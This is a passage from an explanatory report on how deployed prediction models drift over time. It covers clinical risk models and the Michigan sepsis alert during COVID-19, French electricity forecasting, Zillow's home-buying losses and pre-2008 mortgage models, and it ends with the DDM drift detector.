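Newer studies mostly find smaller losses. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment, without changes to the models or their thresholds. Their AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.07. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, worsened earlier. In the first six months, the AUROC of a system that predicted deterioration on the ward fell from 0.82 to 0.81, while its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The slope later reached 0.71, meaning that high predictions were too high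 and low ones too low. Label shift cannot explain this, because it moves all the log-odds by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged, and the prevalence had barely changed. The decline was associated much more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in patient demographics. These associations come from four systems at one organisation, so they suggest a cause but don't prove it.

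Xiong and colleagues used records from 2005 to 2021 to predict suicide attempts among patients of a large US hospital group, and compared older models with models that also had the current year's data. A model fitted to all the data available at the time lost about 5 per cent of its AUROC advantage over guessing after two years and 12 per cent after eight. For a model with an AUROC of 0.80, the eight-year loss is about 0.04. Models fitted to a single year lost more than 17 per cent in eight years. The method Xiong and colleagues propose, which prepares a model for mixtures of past relations between inputs and outcomes, lost about 8 per cent, but it relies on future changes resembling earlier ones.

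How quickly a model goes out of date depends heavily on the task. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) reports that models for classifying network traffic lose significant precision within a week or two. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study in which four models remained effective for over a year before they declined. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of neural network on data up to a given date and tested them on later periods. The best image models lost about 14 points of accuracy at telling boys from girls in US school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, and most models lost about 3 points on a related score when classifying scientific papers by topic.

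Holzinger and Colletti also found that on two of their three tasks the models that were most accurate at first lost accuracy fastest. They think these models rely on details specific to a period, such as hairstyles, although they did not isolate the details responsible. These models were still well ahead on average, which weakens the case for choosing a simple model. The best image models fell from about 93 to 79 per cent accuracy, while the steadiest one started at about 69 and lost 7 points. The lead disappeared only in the most distant years, when every model did little better than guessing.

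Some models have performed well on data collected years after their training data. Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had an AUROC of 0.85 and the 2017 model 0.88, and the 2013 model did best. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* reports that a model fitted to Catalan data from 2010–2015 scored 0.747 on that data and 0.741 on patients from 2016 to 2019, using a measure similar to the AUROC.

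In the Hong Kong study, Zhao and colleagues found that training on ten-year-old data rather than recent data lowered AUROC by about 0.03. This does not show whether a model deteriorates over time. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that showing deterioration requires testing the same model at several times, not on one fixed later period. Zhao and colleagues also report that APACHE IV, an established scoring system, overestimated deaths in Hong Kong throughout the period, although its AUROC on the same patients was 0.875. A model can keep ranking patients well while its risk estimates are wrong, and the yearly comparison for deaths used only AUROC, which measures ranking. They also excluded the 33,251 of 140,904 admissions that had missing values, so their test could not have detected the kind of change that accompanied the decline in Kopanitsa's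 four systems.

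## What happened to deployed models when the pandemic began?

COVID-19 changed the data that many models relied on within the same few weeks of early 2020. Drift often has no clear starting date, so this gave researchers an unusual chance to compare the same model before and after drift began. A University of Michigan hospital switched its model off, and members of its staff published the reasons.

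### The Michigan sepsis alert

The hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely installed product of Epic Systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. According to Piatek's article on the hospital's website, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the hospital set its alert threshold at 6.

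In April 2020 the hospital switched off its sepsis alert. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute this to spurious alerts caused by changes in patients' demographic characteristics in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They add that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, presumably because a virus now caused much of the fever on the wards. The letter therefore describes both covariate shift and concept drift, but it does not measure how much each contributed.

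Nurses were the first to report a problem, saying that alerts had reached a level that felt untenable. The committee that governs the hospital's clinical AI then decided to turn the model off. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) dates the pause to between three and four weeks after Michigan's first COVID-19 hospitalisation. Neither paper mentions anyone measuring the model's accuracy before the decision. The nurses could see the patients for themselves, and their complaints reached people with the authority to act.

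This kind of feedback exposes false alarms much better than missed cases, because a nurse notices an alert for a patient who seems fine but gets no signal when an alert is missing. DHInsights' trade article *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of nearly 30,000 patients in which the sepsis algorithm missed two thirds of cases. The article links this to the pandemic, but the patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model may never have been adequate at Michigan, so this is not a clear example of a stale process model.

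### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues checked whether the nurses' reports matched the records. They collected the model's scores from November 2019 to April 2020 at 24 hospitals in four health systems that were based in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St Louis. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case and calculated how many alerts a threshold of 6 would produce, counting at most one per patient per day.

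| Weeks after first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent and the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent. One week after the first case, the number of alerts had dipped, but the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise. That share generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones.

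Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and these counts do not show that it had. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a sound model should produce more alerts for sicker patients. But cancelling operations can raise only the share of patients with an alert, not the number of alerts. Even if the 3,525 patients who were no longer there had never set off an alert, the share would have risen only to 14 per cent (953 of 6,634). The 410 extra alerts a day must have come mostly from patients who were newly arrived or sicker than before.

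Some of those patients may well have been in danger. But Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate alert could prompt a response that did not suit a patient with COVID-19. In STAMP's terms, a correct score could still lead to an action that was wrong for the context.

Karandeep Singh, who heads the Michigan committee, is an author of both papers, so the published account comes largely from the people who made the decision. The July 2021 letter treats the cause as settled, but the 24-hospital study, published in November, says only that dataset shift could have been responsible, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

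### Emergency departments and veterans' care

Much of the other hospital evidence comes from running models on past records. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 40,309 emergency department visits in Southampton, England, to predict at triage which patients the hospital would admit. Its AUROC was 0.856 on later pre-pandemic visits and 0.826 on 4,726 visits during the pandemic. When they set the model to catch 75 per cent of admissions in both periods, the extra errors during the pandemic were all false alarms.

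The Southampton model improved on one measure, average precision, which summarises how often a predicted admission is correct. It rose because a larger share of the people who still came to the department needed admission. The records also changed, because the department had no "COVID-19" category at first and staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". Once the category was added, a model trained earlier would have treated it as missing data. Duckworth and colleagues could not tell from the performance figures whether the loss came from covariate shift or concept drift.

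The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm nationwide to estimate the chance that a veteran will go into hospital or die within 90 days, and staff treat the top 10 per cent of scores as high risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found no significant drift before the pandemic. However, the share of high-risk veterans who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3 per cent for the 2016 scores to 14.3 per cent for the 2020 scores, which corresponds to 18,288 more false positives.

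Over the same period, the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent of veterans. The algorithm caught about 48 per cent of cases in both years. Because it always flags a tenth of veterans, the rarer outcome alone would have cut the share of correct flags to about 14.4 per cent, which is almost the whole decline. Kolla and colleagues also name shifts in inputs such as outpatient visits and blood tests as contributors, but refitting the algorithm without those inputs did not reduce the drift. The drop in the outcome is also hard to interpret, because hospitalisations can fall when people avoid hospitals as well as when they are healthier.

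### Electricity demand under lockdown

Electricity forecasters get feedback much faster than hospitals, because they learn the true demand within a day. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) studied the type of model that EDF, France's main electricity supplier and the researchers' employer, uses as its lead forecasting tool. This type of model adds up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and so on, and uses the demand one day and one week earlier.

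Obst and colleagues fitted the model to data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39 per cent from September to mid-March, 4.83 per cent in the first month of lockdown, and 3.12 per cent from mid-April to early June. The model kept predicting too much demand, and experts had to correct such forecasts by hand. Obst and colleagues warn that poor forecasts are expensive and threaten the network's operation.

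The model had accurate information about the current state, since the previous day's demand was one of its inputs, but the relation it had learned between one day's demand and the next was out of date. It had learned that demand rises from Sunday to Monday and falls from Friday to Saturday, as it normally does. Under lockdown, demand on every day came to resemble a Saturday's. When Obst and colleagues adjusted the model to lockdown data, almost the only weights that changed were those on recent demand. The weight for Monday fell the most, and the weight for Saturday rose sharply.

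In one repair, they kept the old curves but gave each a multiplier, which a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as data arrive, adjusted after every forecast:

new multipliers = old multipliers + gain × (actual demand − forecast)

The heating controller lacked this comparison. The filter alone cut the first month's error only to 3.66 per cent, because the researchers had set the gain to suit the slower changes of earlier years. When they raised the filter's uncertainty about its multipliers on the day lockdown behaviour began, the gain became large, and the error fell to 2.73 per cent in the first month and 1.62 per cent in the second period. The filter learned the new relation from the data, but the researchers had to give it the date of the change.

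Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues also tried adding the Italian change to the French model. For the first two days, this cut the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. By the second period, the corrected model's error was 6.09 per cent, about twice that of the uncorrected model, because Italian demand had recovered faster. They ran all these tests afterwards, using actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so the errors would have been somewhat larger in live use.

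French electricity demand returned almost to its earlier level once pandemic restrictions ended, according to *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024). When given the lockdown dates, the paper's model estimated that lockdowns had cut demand by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany. Forecasters could not have known those dates in advance, and in France a model that followed the recent level of demand did better without them.

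### Banks

There is much less evidence on banks. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that about 35 per cent of banks in an August 2020 Bank of England survey had seen a negative effect on the performance of their machine-learning models. It gives the likely cause as large movements in unemployment and in mortgage forbearance (lenders' concessions to borrowers who cannot keep up repayments), which meant that banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well.

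The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports a survey of 26 banks with about 88 per cent of UK bank assets, so the 35 per cent that reported harm were only about nine banks. Banks could describe an effect as small or large, but they were not asked for error rates. The other banks' answers are also hard to interpret, since a bank that did not monitor its models closely might not have noticed any harm. The Bank of England concluded that models need more continuous monitoring than one-off tests provide.

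### Ranking and probability

During the pandemic, several models still ranked patients by risk in roughly the right order (*discrimination*, which the AUROC measures), but their predicted probabilities were no longer accurate (*calibration*).

Suppose a well-calibrated model predicts deaths among 1,000 patients, and a new treatment then halves everyone's odds of dying:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths with the new treatment |
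|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 26 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 53 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 86 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 165 |

The model now predicts 58 per cent too many deaths, but it still ranks the groups in the right order, and its AUROC barely changes (0.755 before and 0.759 after).

Developers can correct this error in the same way as the ward alarm's after label shift, by multiplying everyone's odds by one number. Many risk models have the form

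log-odds of death = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where the *x*s are the patient's measurements. In such a model, halving everyone's odds only means subtracting 0.69 from the intercept *a*. *Regional performance variation in external validation of four prediction models* describes a real case, in which four models of COVID-19 severity were all poorly calibrated for patients in London and Oslo. Resetting the intercept to match the local frequency of the outcome improved them and left discrimination as it was.

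Other studies of COVID-19 models found a similar pattern. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* tested a model from early in the pandemic on 2,892 later admissions to the same six hospitals. The model did only slightly worse on most measures, but a smaller share of its warnings were correct, probably because fewer patients were dying or needing ventilation. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (2022), a pooled analysis of earlier models, found calibration problems in all of them, and most predicted too many deaths.

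A new intercept does not help for long if the base rate keeps changing. In *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* (2022), models with no measure of infection prevalence ranked people well in other regions and later periods, but their predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated. Adding such a measure helped only if the measure was good, and calibration declined again when infections followed a pattern absent from the training data. A new intercept also cannot correct a change in the slope, such as the one in the ward system that Kopanitsa followed.

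Whether poor calibration matters depends on what people do with the score. A doctor who has time for ten patients and wants to see the most urgent ones needs only the ranking. An alert with a fixed threshold depends on the level of the scores, so Michigan's alerts could multiply. The veterans' algorithm always flags the top tenth, so the number of flags stayed the same while more of them were wrong.

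Calibration also matters to planners who add up patients' admission probabilities to estimate how many beds they will need. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained an admission model on emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 on the training data. But its average error in predicting daily bed demand rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds, or about 12 per cent of daily admissions. Performance was worst in early 2022, when the state had its first major COVID-19 wave.

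Some models lost little accuracy after the pandemic began. According to *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (2026), a model that predicted deaths from lung cancer in the United States had an AUROC of 0.840 on later patients and stayed calibrated without any correction. In *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* (2026), an infection model for rehabilitation patients kept an AUROC of about 0.708 when it was fitted to data from 2018–2019 and tested on data from 2020–2025, but neither its main inputs nor the infection rate had changed significantly. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (2026), a system for finding self-harm in emergency notes caught 79 per cent of cases in its original test and 76 per cent in 2018–2021, with a dip in early 2020.

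In one hospital, the pandemic seems to have made the prediction task easier. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) reports that a model that predicts *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, did slightly better in 2020 than in 2019. It suggests that stricter precautions stopped patients from catching the infection on the ward, so more of the remaining cases were in people who already carried it when admitted. To find those cases, a model has to recognise only who is susceptible, not who will be exposed.

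### After the first wave

Some old models became accurate again when conditions changed after the lockdowns. In *Unraveling the drivers of leptospirosis risk in Thailand using machine learning* (2025), a model of the disease performed worst in 2021, then returned to its pre-pandemic accuracy in 2022, with an AUROC of 0.951. Refitting the model to 2021 data might have replaced it just before its accuracy returned.

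In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) tested models that predict death after surgery at a Munich hospital. A model trained on data from before the pandemic had an AUROC of 0.951 on that period, 0.914 in the first wave and 0.931 in the following summer. Adding the first wave's data to the training set lowered the summer AUROC to 0.907. The same addition lowered a neural network's summer AUROC from 0.907 to 0.747. Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early on a change that may be temporary.

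The conclusion is reasonable, but this experiment supports it only weakly. First-wave patients made up about 2 per cent of the second models' training data, and both second models did worse than the first models on their own training period (0.923 against 0.951 for the non-network models, and 0.877 against 0.942 for the networks). Something else about the refitting, such as its settings, may have made them worse. The summer test included only 61 deaths, and in the second wave the two non-network models scored about the same, at 0.942 and 0.944.

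Elsewhere the old conditions did not return. In *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning* (2026), a model fitted to Taiwanese data from 2008–2018 predicted 2 per cent too many hospital cases for 2019, but 40 per cent too many for 2019–2024 as a whole. A model fitted to 2023 and most of 2024 predicted 8 per cent too many, but it was tested on only 11 weeks and explained little of the week-to-week variation. French electricity demand changed again in the energy crisis of 2022, when the government asked people to save energy. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) found that mobile-phone data on people's locations improved the best existing forecasts in that period.

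Forecasting methods that use only recent demand did not drift after the lockdowns, according to *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021), but they missed the effect of the weather. The winning entry combined models of the weather's effect with continuous updating by Kalman filters. In the Western Australian study, refitting every six months cut the error in predicted beds from 7.4 to 4.0 a day, but the error still grew over the years. Williams and colleagues suggest this was because each refit used all the earlier data, so recent patterns made up only a small part of the data.

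More recent training data are not always better. *An investigation into the impact of temporality on COVID-19 infection and mortality* (2025) compared models that predicted who would test positive in 2022. The model trained on 2022 data had an AUROC of 0.675, compared with 0.648 for the one trained on 2020 data and 0.604 for the one trained on 2021 data. Leaving out the pandemic years doesn't always help either. *Time-series-based forecasting of accident-related referrals to Maharaj Nakorn Chiang Mai Hospital* (2026) forecast referrals to a Thai hospital in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts missed by about 40 referrals on average when the training data left out 2019 to 2022, and by 19 when they included those years but left out the years before 2011.

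## Why do pricing models fail when the market turns?

A company that buys homes to resell may wait months to find out whether its price forecasts were right, whereas French electricity forecasters during the lockdowns could check theirs against actual demand a day later. The company keeps buying homes while it waits. Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, closed its home-buying business in November 2021 and blamed its price forecasts. The forecasts were wrong, but Zillow's managers had also deliberately raised its bids, and it is hard to separate the two causes.

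### Zillow Offers

Zillow earned its money from advertising and referral fees until 2018, when it launched Zillow Offers, an *iBuying* ("instant buying") business. An iBuyer prices a home by algorithm, makes a quick cash offer, does some repairs and puts the home back on the market. According to the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which shareholders filed against the company, chief executive Rich Barton wanted Zillow Offers to reach 5,000 homes a month by 2024.

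On 2 November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would wind the business down and cut about a quarter of its staff, who numbered more than 6,400 according to Michigan Public (2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. Barton attributed the closure to "unpredictability in forecasting home prices".

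The figures below come from the complaint, the earnings call and Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results*. The return is the share of the sale price that Zillow kept after the costs of buying, renovating, holding and selling each home, but before interest.

| 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | In stock at the end | Return per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 | +5.5% |
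| April–June | 3,805 | 2,086 | 3,142 | +5.8% |
| July–September | 9,680 | 3,032 | 9,790 | +2.4% |
| October–December | 8,594 | | | −5% to −7% (expected) |

Zillow still made a profit on the homes it sold from July to September, but it wrote down its unsold homes by about $31,000 each. It stopped signing new contracts in mid-October but still had to complete thousands of purchases it had already agreed to.

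### The control loop and its delay

In STAMP's terms, the controller was a combination of pricing software, analysts and managers, and the controlled process was a stock of homes and the money tied up in it. The loop had six steps:

1. A model forecasts what a home will sell for in three to six months.
2. Zillow subtracts its expected costs and makes an offer.
3. The owner accepts, and the purchase closes some weeks or months later.
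4. Contractors renovate the home.
5. Zillow lists the home and sells it.
6. The sale price shows how far off the forecast was, and Zillow can correct the model.

The process model here includes an estimate of how fast prices are rising, and only the last step, the resale, tests that estimate. Zillow had owned the homes it sold between July and September 2021 for an average of 74 days. That average excludes unsold homes, so it understates the delay for the homes that were hardest to sell.

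Suppose a company forecasts that prices will rise by 1.5 per cent a month, and expects to resell each home four months after it makes an offer. It expects a home worth $400,000 today to sell for 400,000 × 1.015⁴, or about $424,500, and sets its offer accordingly. If growth stops on the day the company starts buying, the home sells for $400,000, so the offer was about $24,500 too high, or 6 per cent of the home's value. The company learns this only when the first home sells. At 100 purchases a month, it has bought 400 homes by then and overpaid by $9.8 million. If it instead buys 100 homes in the first month and doubles its purchases every month, it has bought 1,500 homes and overpaid by almost $37 million.

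A company that was already trading when growth stopped would get some earlier warning. Its sale prices would fall about 1.5 per cent short of the forecast in the first month, 3 per cent in the second, and so on up to 6 per cent. But if it had been earning 5 per cent on each home, it would still be selling at a profit three months after the market turned. Statisticians call the wait for the true outcome "label delay", and it limits automated drift detectors in the same way.

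The rate of 1.5 per cent a month is realistic, because it compounds to 19.6 per cent a year, and US home prices rose by a record 19.9 per cent in the year to August 2021 (Fortune, 2021). The complete stop is unrealistic for the country as a whole, since home values in October 2021 were still 19.2 per cent higher than a year earlier on Zillow's index (2021). If growth had slowed from 1.5 to 1 per cent a month, the four-month forecast would have been only 2 per cent too high.

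### How the forecasts went wrong

On Zillow's third-quarter earnings call, chief financial officer Allen Parker told investors that the company's forecasts had failed to keep up with rising prices in the first half of the year (Zillow, 2021). In the second half, prices rose much more slowly, the forecasts were too high, and Zillow had bought homes for more than it could resell them for.

Barton said that Zillow had used historical data and many simulations to test whether it could forecast prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to keep its return within two percentage points of breaking even. But the historical data contained nothing like 2021. The largest 12-month rise before the 2008 crisis was 14.1 per cent, by *Fortune*'s figures. Zillow's public forecasts had already missed the start of the boom. At the beginning of the pandemic, it predicted that prices would fall by 2 to 3 per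 cent between April 2020 and April 2021, but they rose steeply, according to *Fortune* (2021).

In June 2021, Zillow released a neural-network version of the Zestimate, its public estimate of a home's value, and said the new version would react faster to market trends. By then it was using the Zestimate as an opening cash offer on about 900,000 homes. A better estimate of a home's current value gives a forecaster a better starting point, but it does not show how much prices will rise before Zillow resells the home.

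Barton thought Zillow could probably solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but that it would be naive to assume that nothing so disruptive would happen again. Zillow needed to become much larger to make consistent profits, and at 10 or 20 times the size, a similar error might endanger the whole company. He had changed his mind about how large the forecast errors could be, and Zillow could have corrected its price forecasts without noticing that it had underestimated those errors.

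### Bids that managers raised

The shareholders instead allege that Zillow's managers saw early in 2021 that the business was missing its purchase targets and falling behind its rival Opendoor, and responded with a plan called Project Ketchup. Under this plan, they say, Zillow's software added a percentage to the price that its algorithm and analysts had produced. The complaint relies on press reports and accounts from five former employees. One of them, a senior data scientist, said the first add-on was about 4 per cent around the end of May, and that by July the total averaged 7 to 8 per cent across the country.

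No court has ruled on these allegations. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024) allowed the investors to sue as a group, and an appeals court upheld that decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025). The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's docket page for *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. It will be about whether Zillow misled its investors, so it may not establish why the homes lost money.

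If the add-ons were as large as the data scientist remembered, they could account for most of the fall in Zillow's return. The return went from a gain of 5.8 per cent in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth, a swing of 11 to 13 points. A home's purchase price was about nine tenths of its resale price, so raising bids by 7 or 8 per cent would take about seven points off the return, leaving four to six points for slower growth, longer holding periods and other causes to explain. This rough estimate relies on one person's memory and assumes that the homes Zillow bought had average add-ons, although owners were presumably more likely to accept the largest ones.

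But the add-ons may have been forecasts. Zillow's offers in early 2021 had been too low, and an increase of 4 per cent would have cut a return of 5.8 per cent to just over 2 per cent, close to the top of the target range. A second former employee, who priced homes for Zillow, believed the add-ons reflected the prices that the machine-learning team expected in 60 to 90 days, though he could give no specific basis for this. He recalled that they applied to about a tenth of offers at first and 90 per cent by September, and said they continued until November. If he is right, managers corrected for the model's lag behind the market with an increase that suited the spring but was out of date once growth slowed.

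A controller that makes large corrections based on late feedback tends to overshoot, like someone who keeps turning up a shower that takes a minute to get hot. Large corrections to the electricity forecasts were safe during the lockdown because the next day's demand showed whether they had gone too far.

Zillow also had faster feedback on its prices than its own resales. The analyst said he reviewed homes that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days and always found that they would have sold at his original price. Colleagues complained about the add-ons on an internal messaging channel, but the machine-learning team insisted the system was working correctly. On 4 October, analysts at RBC Capital Markets concluded from price cuts on Zillow's Phoenix listings that it had overpaid for many homes. Four weeks later KeyBanc, another investment bank, found that Zillow was listing 66 per cent of its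 homes below what it had paid, at an average discount of 4.5 per cent.

### Renovation delays

When Zillow paused its purchases in October, it blamed a backlog of renovations and a shortage of labour. The shareholders blame Zillow for the backlog, alleging that it cut what it paid contractors by about 20 per cent while buying far more homes, so many contractors refused the work. A former manager in the Southeast said his market usually had about 300 homes under renovation, but by September about 1,000 needed work.

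Holding costs were too small to explain the $304 million write-down. According to the complaint, they were about $208 a day per home, so holding the whole stock for an extra month would cost about $60 million, a fifth of the write-down. Zillow also calculated the write-down by comparing what it had spent on the homes with what it expected to sell them for, less selling costs, so most of it reflects prices.

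Delay could still make a forecasting error worse. In the earlier example, if renovation takes two extra months and the company's forecast allows for them, its offers are 9 per cent too high instead of 6. If the extra months are unexpected, even a company that forecast prices correctly could lose money when prices fall in the meantime. The backlog does explain why Zillow's third-quarter revenue fell short, since it pushed sales into the fourth quarter.

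### Sellers who know more than the algorithm

An algorithm that is right on average can still overpay for every home it buys. Suppose 100 homes would each sell for $400,000, and the algorithm offers $380,000 for half of them and $420,000 for the other half. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the high offers. The company buys 50 homes and overpays by 5 per cent for each, although its average error across all 100 was zero. Economists call this *adverse selection*, where people are more likely to accept a deal when the other side has made a mistake in their favour.

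Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) warned about this before Zillow's losses. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* found that homes attract few dealers like Zillow because they are hard to price and slow to sell. Stanford GSB, where two of the four economists worked, describes a trade-off they found in data from 2013 to 2018 between making offers quickly enough to attract sellers and predicting prices accurately. In their model, a valuation error of just over 5 per cent can make an iBuyer's market share collapse, according to Columbia Business School. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, trace part of the problem to iBuyers' reliance on what sellers report about their own homes.

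Sellers knew their homes better than Zillow did, so adverse selection probably cost it money throughout. Only about 10 per cent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold their homes to Zillow, and these could easily have been the ones whose offers were too high. But sellers had the same advantage in the spring, when Zillow was earning more than 5 per cent per sale, so adverse selection alone cannot explain why its return fell so sharply in the autumn.

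A company that buys homes using a price forecast can lose more when the market changes because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose the forecast assumes growth of 1.5 per cent a month in two cities, and growth stops in one of them. Owners in the growing city have little reason to sell to the company, since they can get as much by waiting. Owners in the other city receive offers 6 per cent above what their homes will fetch, and accept them. The forecast is only 3 per cent too high on average, but the company overpays by 6 per cent for most of the homes it buys.

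Because owners can refuse an offer, a forecast that is too high does more damage than one that is too low. The company misses some profit on a small number of homes when low offers lead owners to refuse, but it loses money on a large number when high offers lead them to accept. Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the quarter when its offers were too low and 9,680 in the quarter when they were too high.

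A sudden rise in acceptances is therefore a warning long before the first resale. Zillow had accurate data showing such a rise, but it took the rise as evidence that its model had improved, and in August 2021 it told shareholders that better pricing models had helped to produce it.

### Opendoor

The 2021 slowdown did not force every iBuyer to close. Opendoor, the company Zillow was trying to catch, faced the same slowdown and kept buying homes. Zillow's difficulties with contractors were also partly its own doing, since a contractor in southern California told *Business Insider* that Opendoor and Redfin, a third iBuyer, often paid more for the same work.

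But Opendoor's survival is weak evidence that it had a better model. It came through the slowdown of 2021, but the market changed more severely in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and prices fell in many cities. In the third quarter of 2022, Opendoor reported a net loss of $928 million, a larger quarterly loss than Zillow's. More than half of it came from writing down the homes Opendoor owned. Redfin closed its own home-buying business that November.

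Opendoor also had more reason than Zillow to continue, because home buying was its main business. Zillow's websites and advertising earned $130 million before tax in the quarter when its home-buying business lost $422 million. In Zillow's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022), Barton listed the reasons for leaving as risk, volatile earnings, a low return on capital and the small share of customers it could serve. A company with no other source of income might have kept going with the same forecasts and losses.

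Public information is not enough to determine how much of Zillow's loss came from the forecasts. Separating the model's error from the amount managers added would require the original forecast, the added amount and the final sale price for each home. Zillow has not published these figures.

### Mortgage models before 2008

Lenders and rating agencies had made a similar mistake with house prices in the years before 2008, and their feedback took even longer to arrive. Suppose a borrower buys a house for $200,000 with a loan of $190,000 and loses her job two years later. If prices have risen by 10 per cent a year, the house is worth $242,000, and she can repay the loan by selling it. If prices have fallen by 10 per cent in total, the house is worth $180,000, and selling it won't cover the loan. The same borrower, with the same loan and the same job loss, is likely to default only in the second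 case.

A model fitted to years of rising house prices will predict a fairly low risk of default for a borrower with a small deposit. If the model leaves out house prices, they are a hidden context, and a fall in prices causes concept drift because the same borrower is now more likely to default. If it includes them, a nationwide fall is an input that was almost absent from its training data. While prices are rising, the missing information does not show up in the model's errors, so the model would look reliable when checked against recent defaults.

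The rating agency Moody's judged mortgage-backed securities with a model that gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices, according to the 2011 report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Moody's did not increase that weight as prices climbed to record levels. It introduced a separate model for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, only in late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006.

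Besides the models, the commission blamed understaffing, Moody's pursuit of market share, and pressure from the financial firms that paid for the ratings. Zillow's shareholders make a similar complaint about its purchase targets. In both cases, the people who could have questioned an optimistic price forecast had a commercial reason to accept it.

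## Can drift be detected before it does harm?

Recent defaults were a poor check on mortgage models during the housing boom. Leveson cites a basic principle of systems theory, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". She adds that a controller can infer the true state of the process only from measured values, which may be late or inaccurate.

A drift detector is a program that infers whether a model has been affected by drift. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) points out that nobody can observe P(Y|X) directly, so detectors have to measure something else. Some count the model's errors, which requires the true outcomes, or *labels*. Others compare recent inputs with older ones, or track the model's outputs, such as how often it predicts a positive case. What a detector measures largely determines which kinds of drift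 it can find and how soon.

### Counting errors

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced a widely used detector called the Drift Detection Method (DDM). It assumes that a model's error rate falls or stays level while the world stays the same, and it looks for a significant rise:

1. After each label arrives, DDM calculates *p*, the share of predictions so far that were wrong, and its standard deviation *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*), where *i* is the number of cases.
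2. Whenever *p* + *s* reaches a new low, it records the two values as *p*_min and *s*_min.
3. If *p* + *s* rises to *p*_min + 2*s*_min, it issues a warning and starts saving cases.
4. If *p* + *s* rises to *p*_min + 3*s*_min, it declares drift, and a new model learns from the saved cases.

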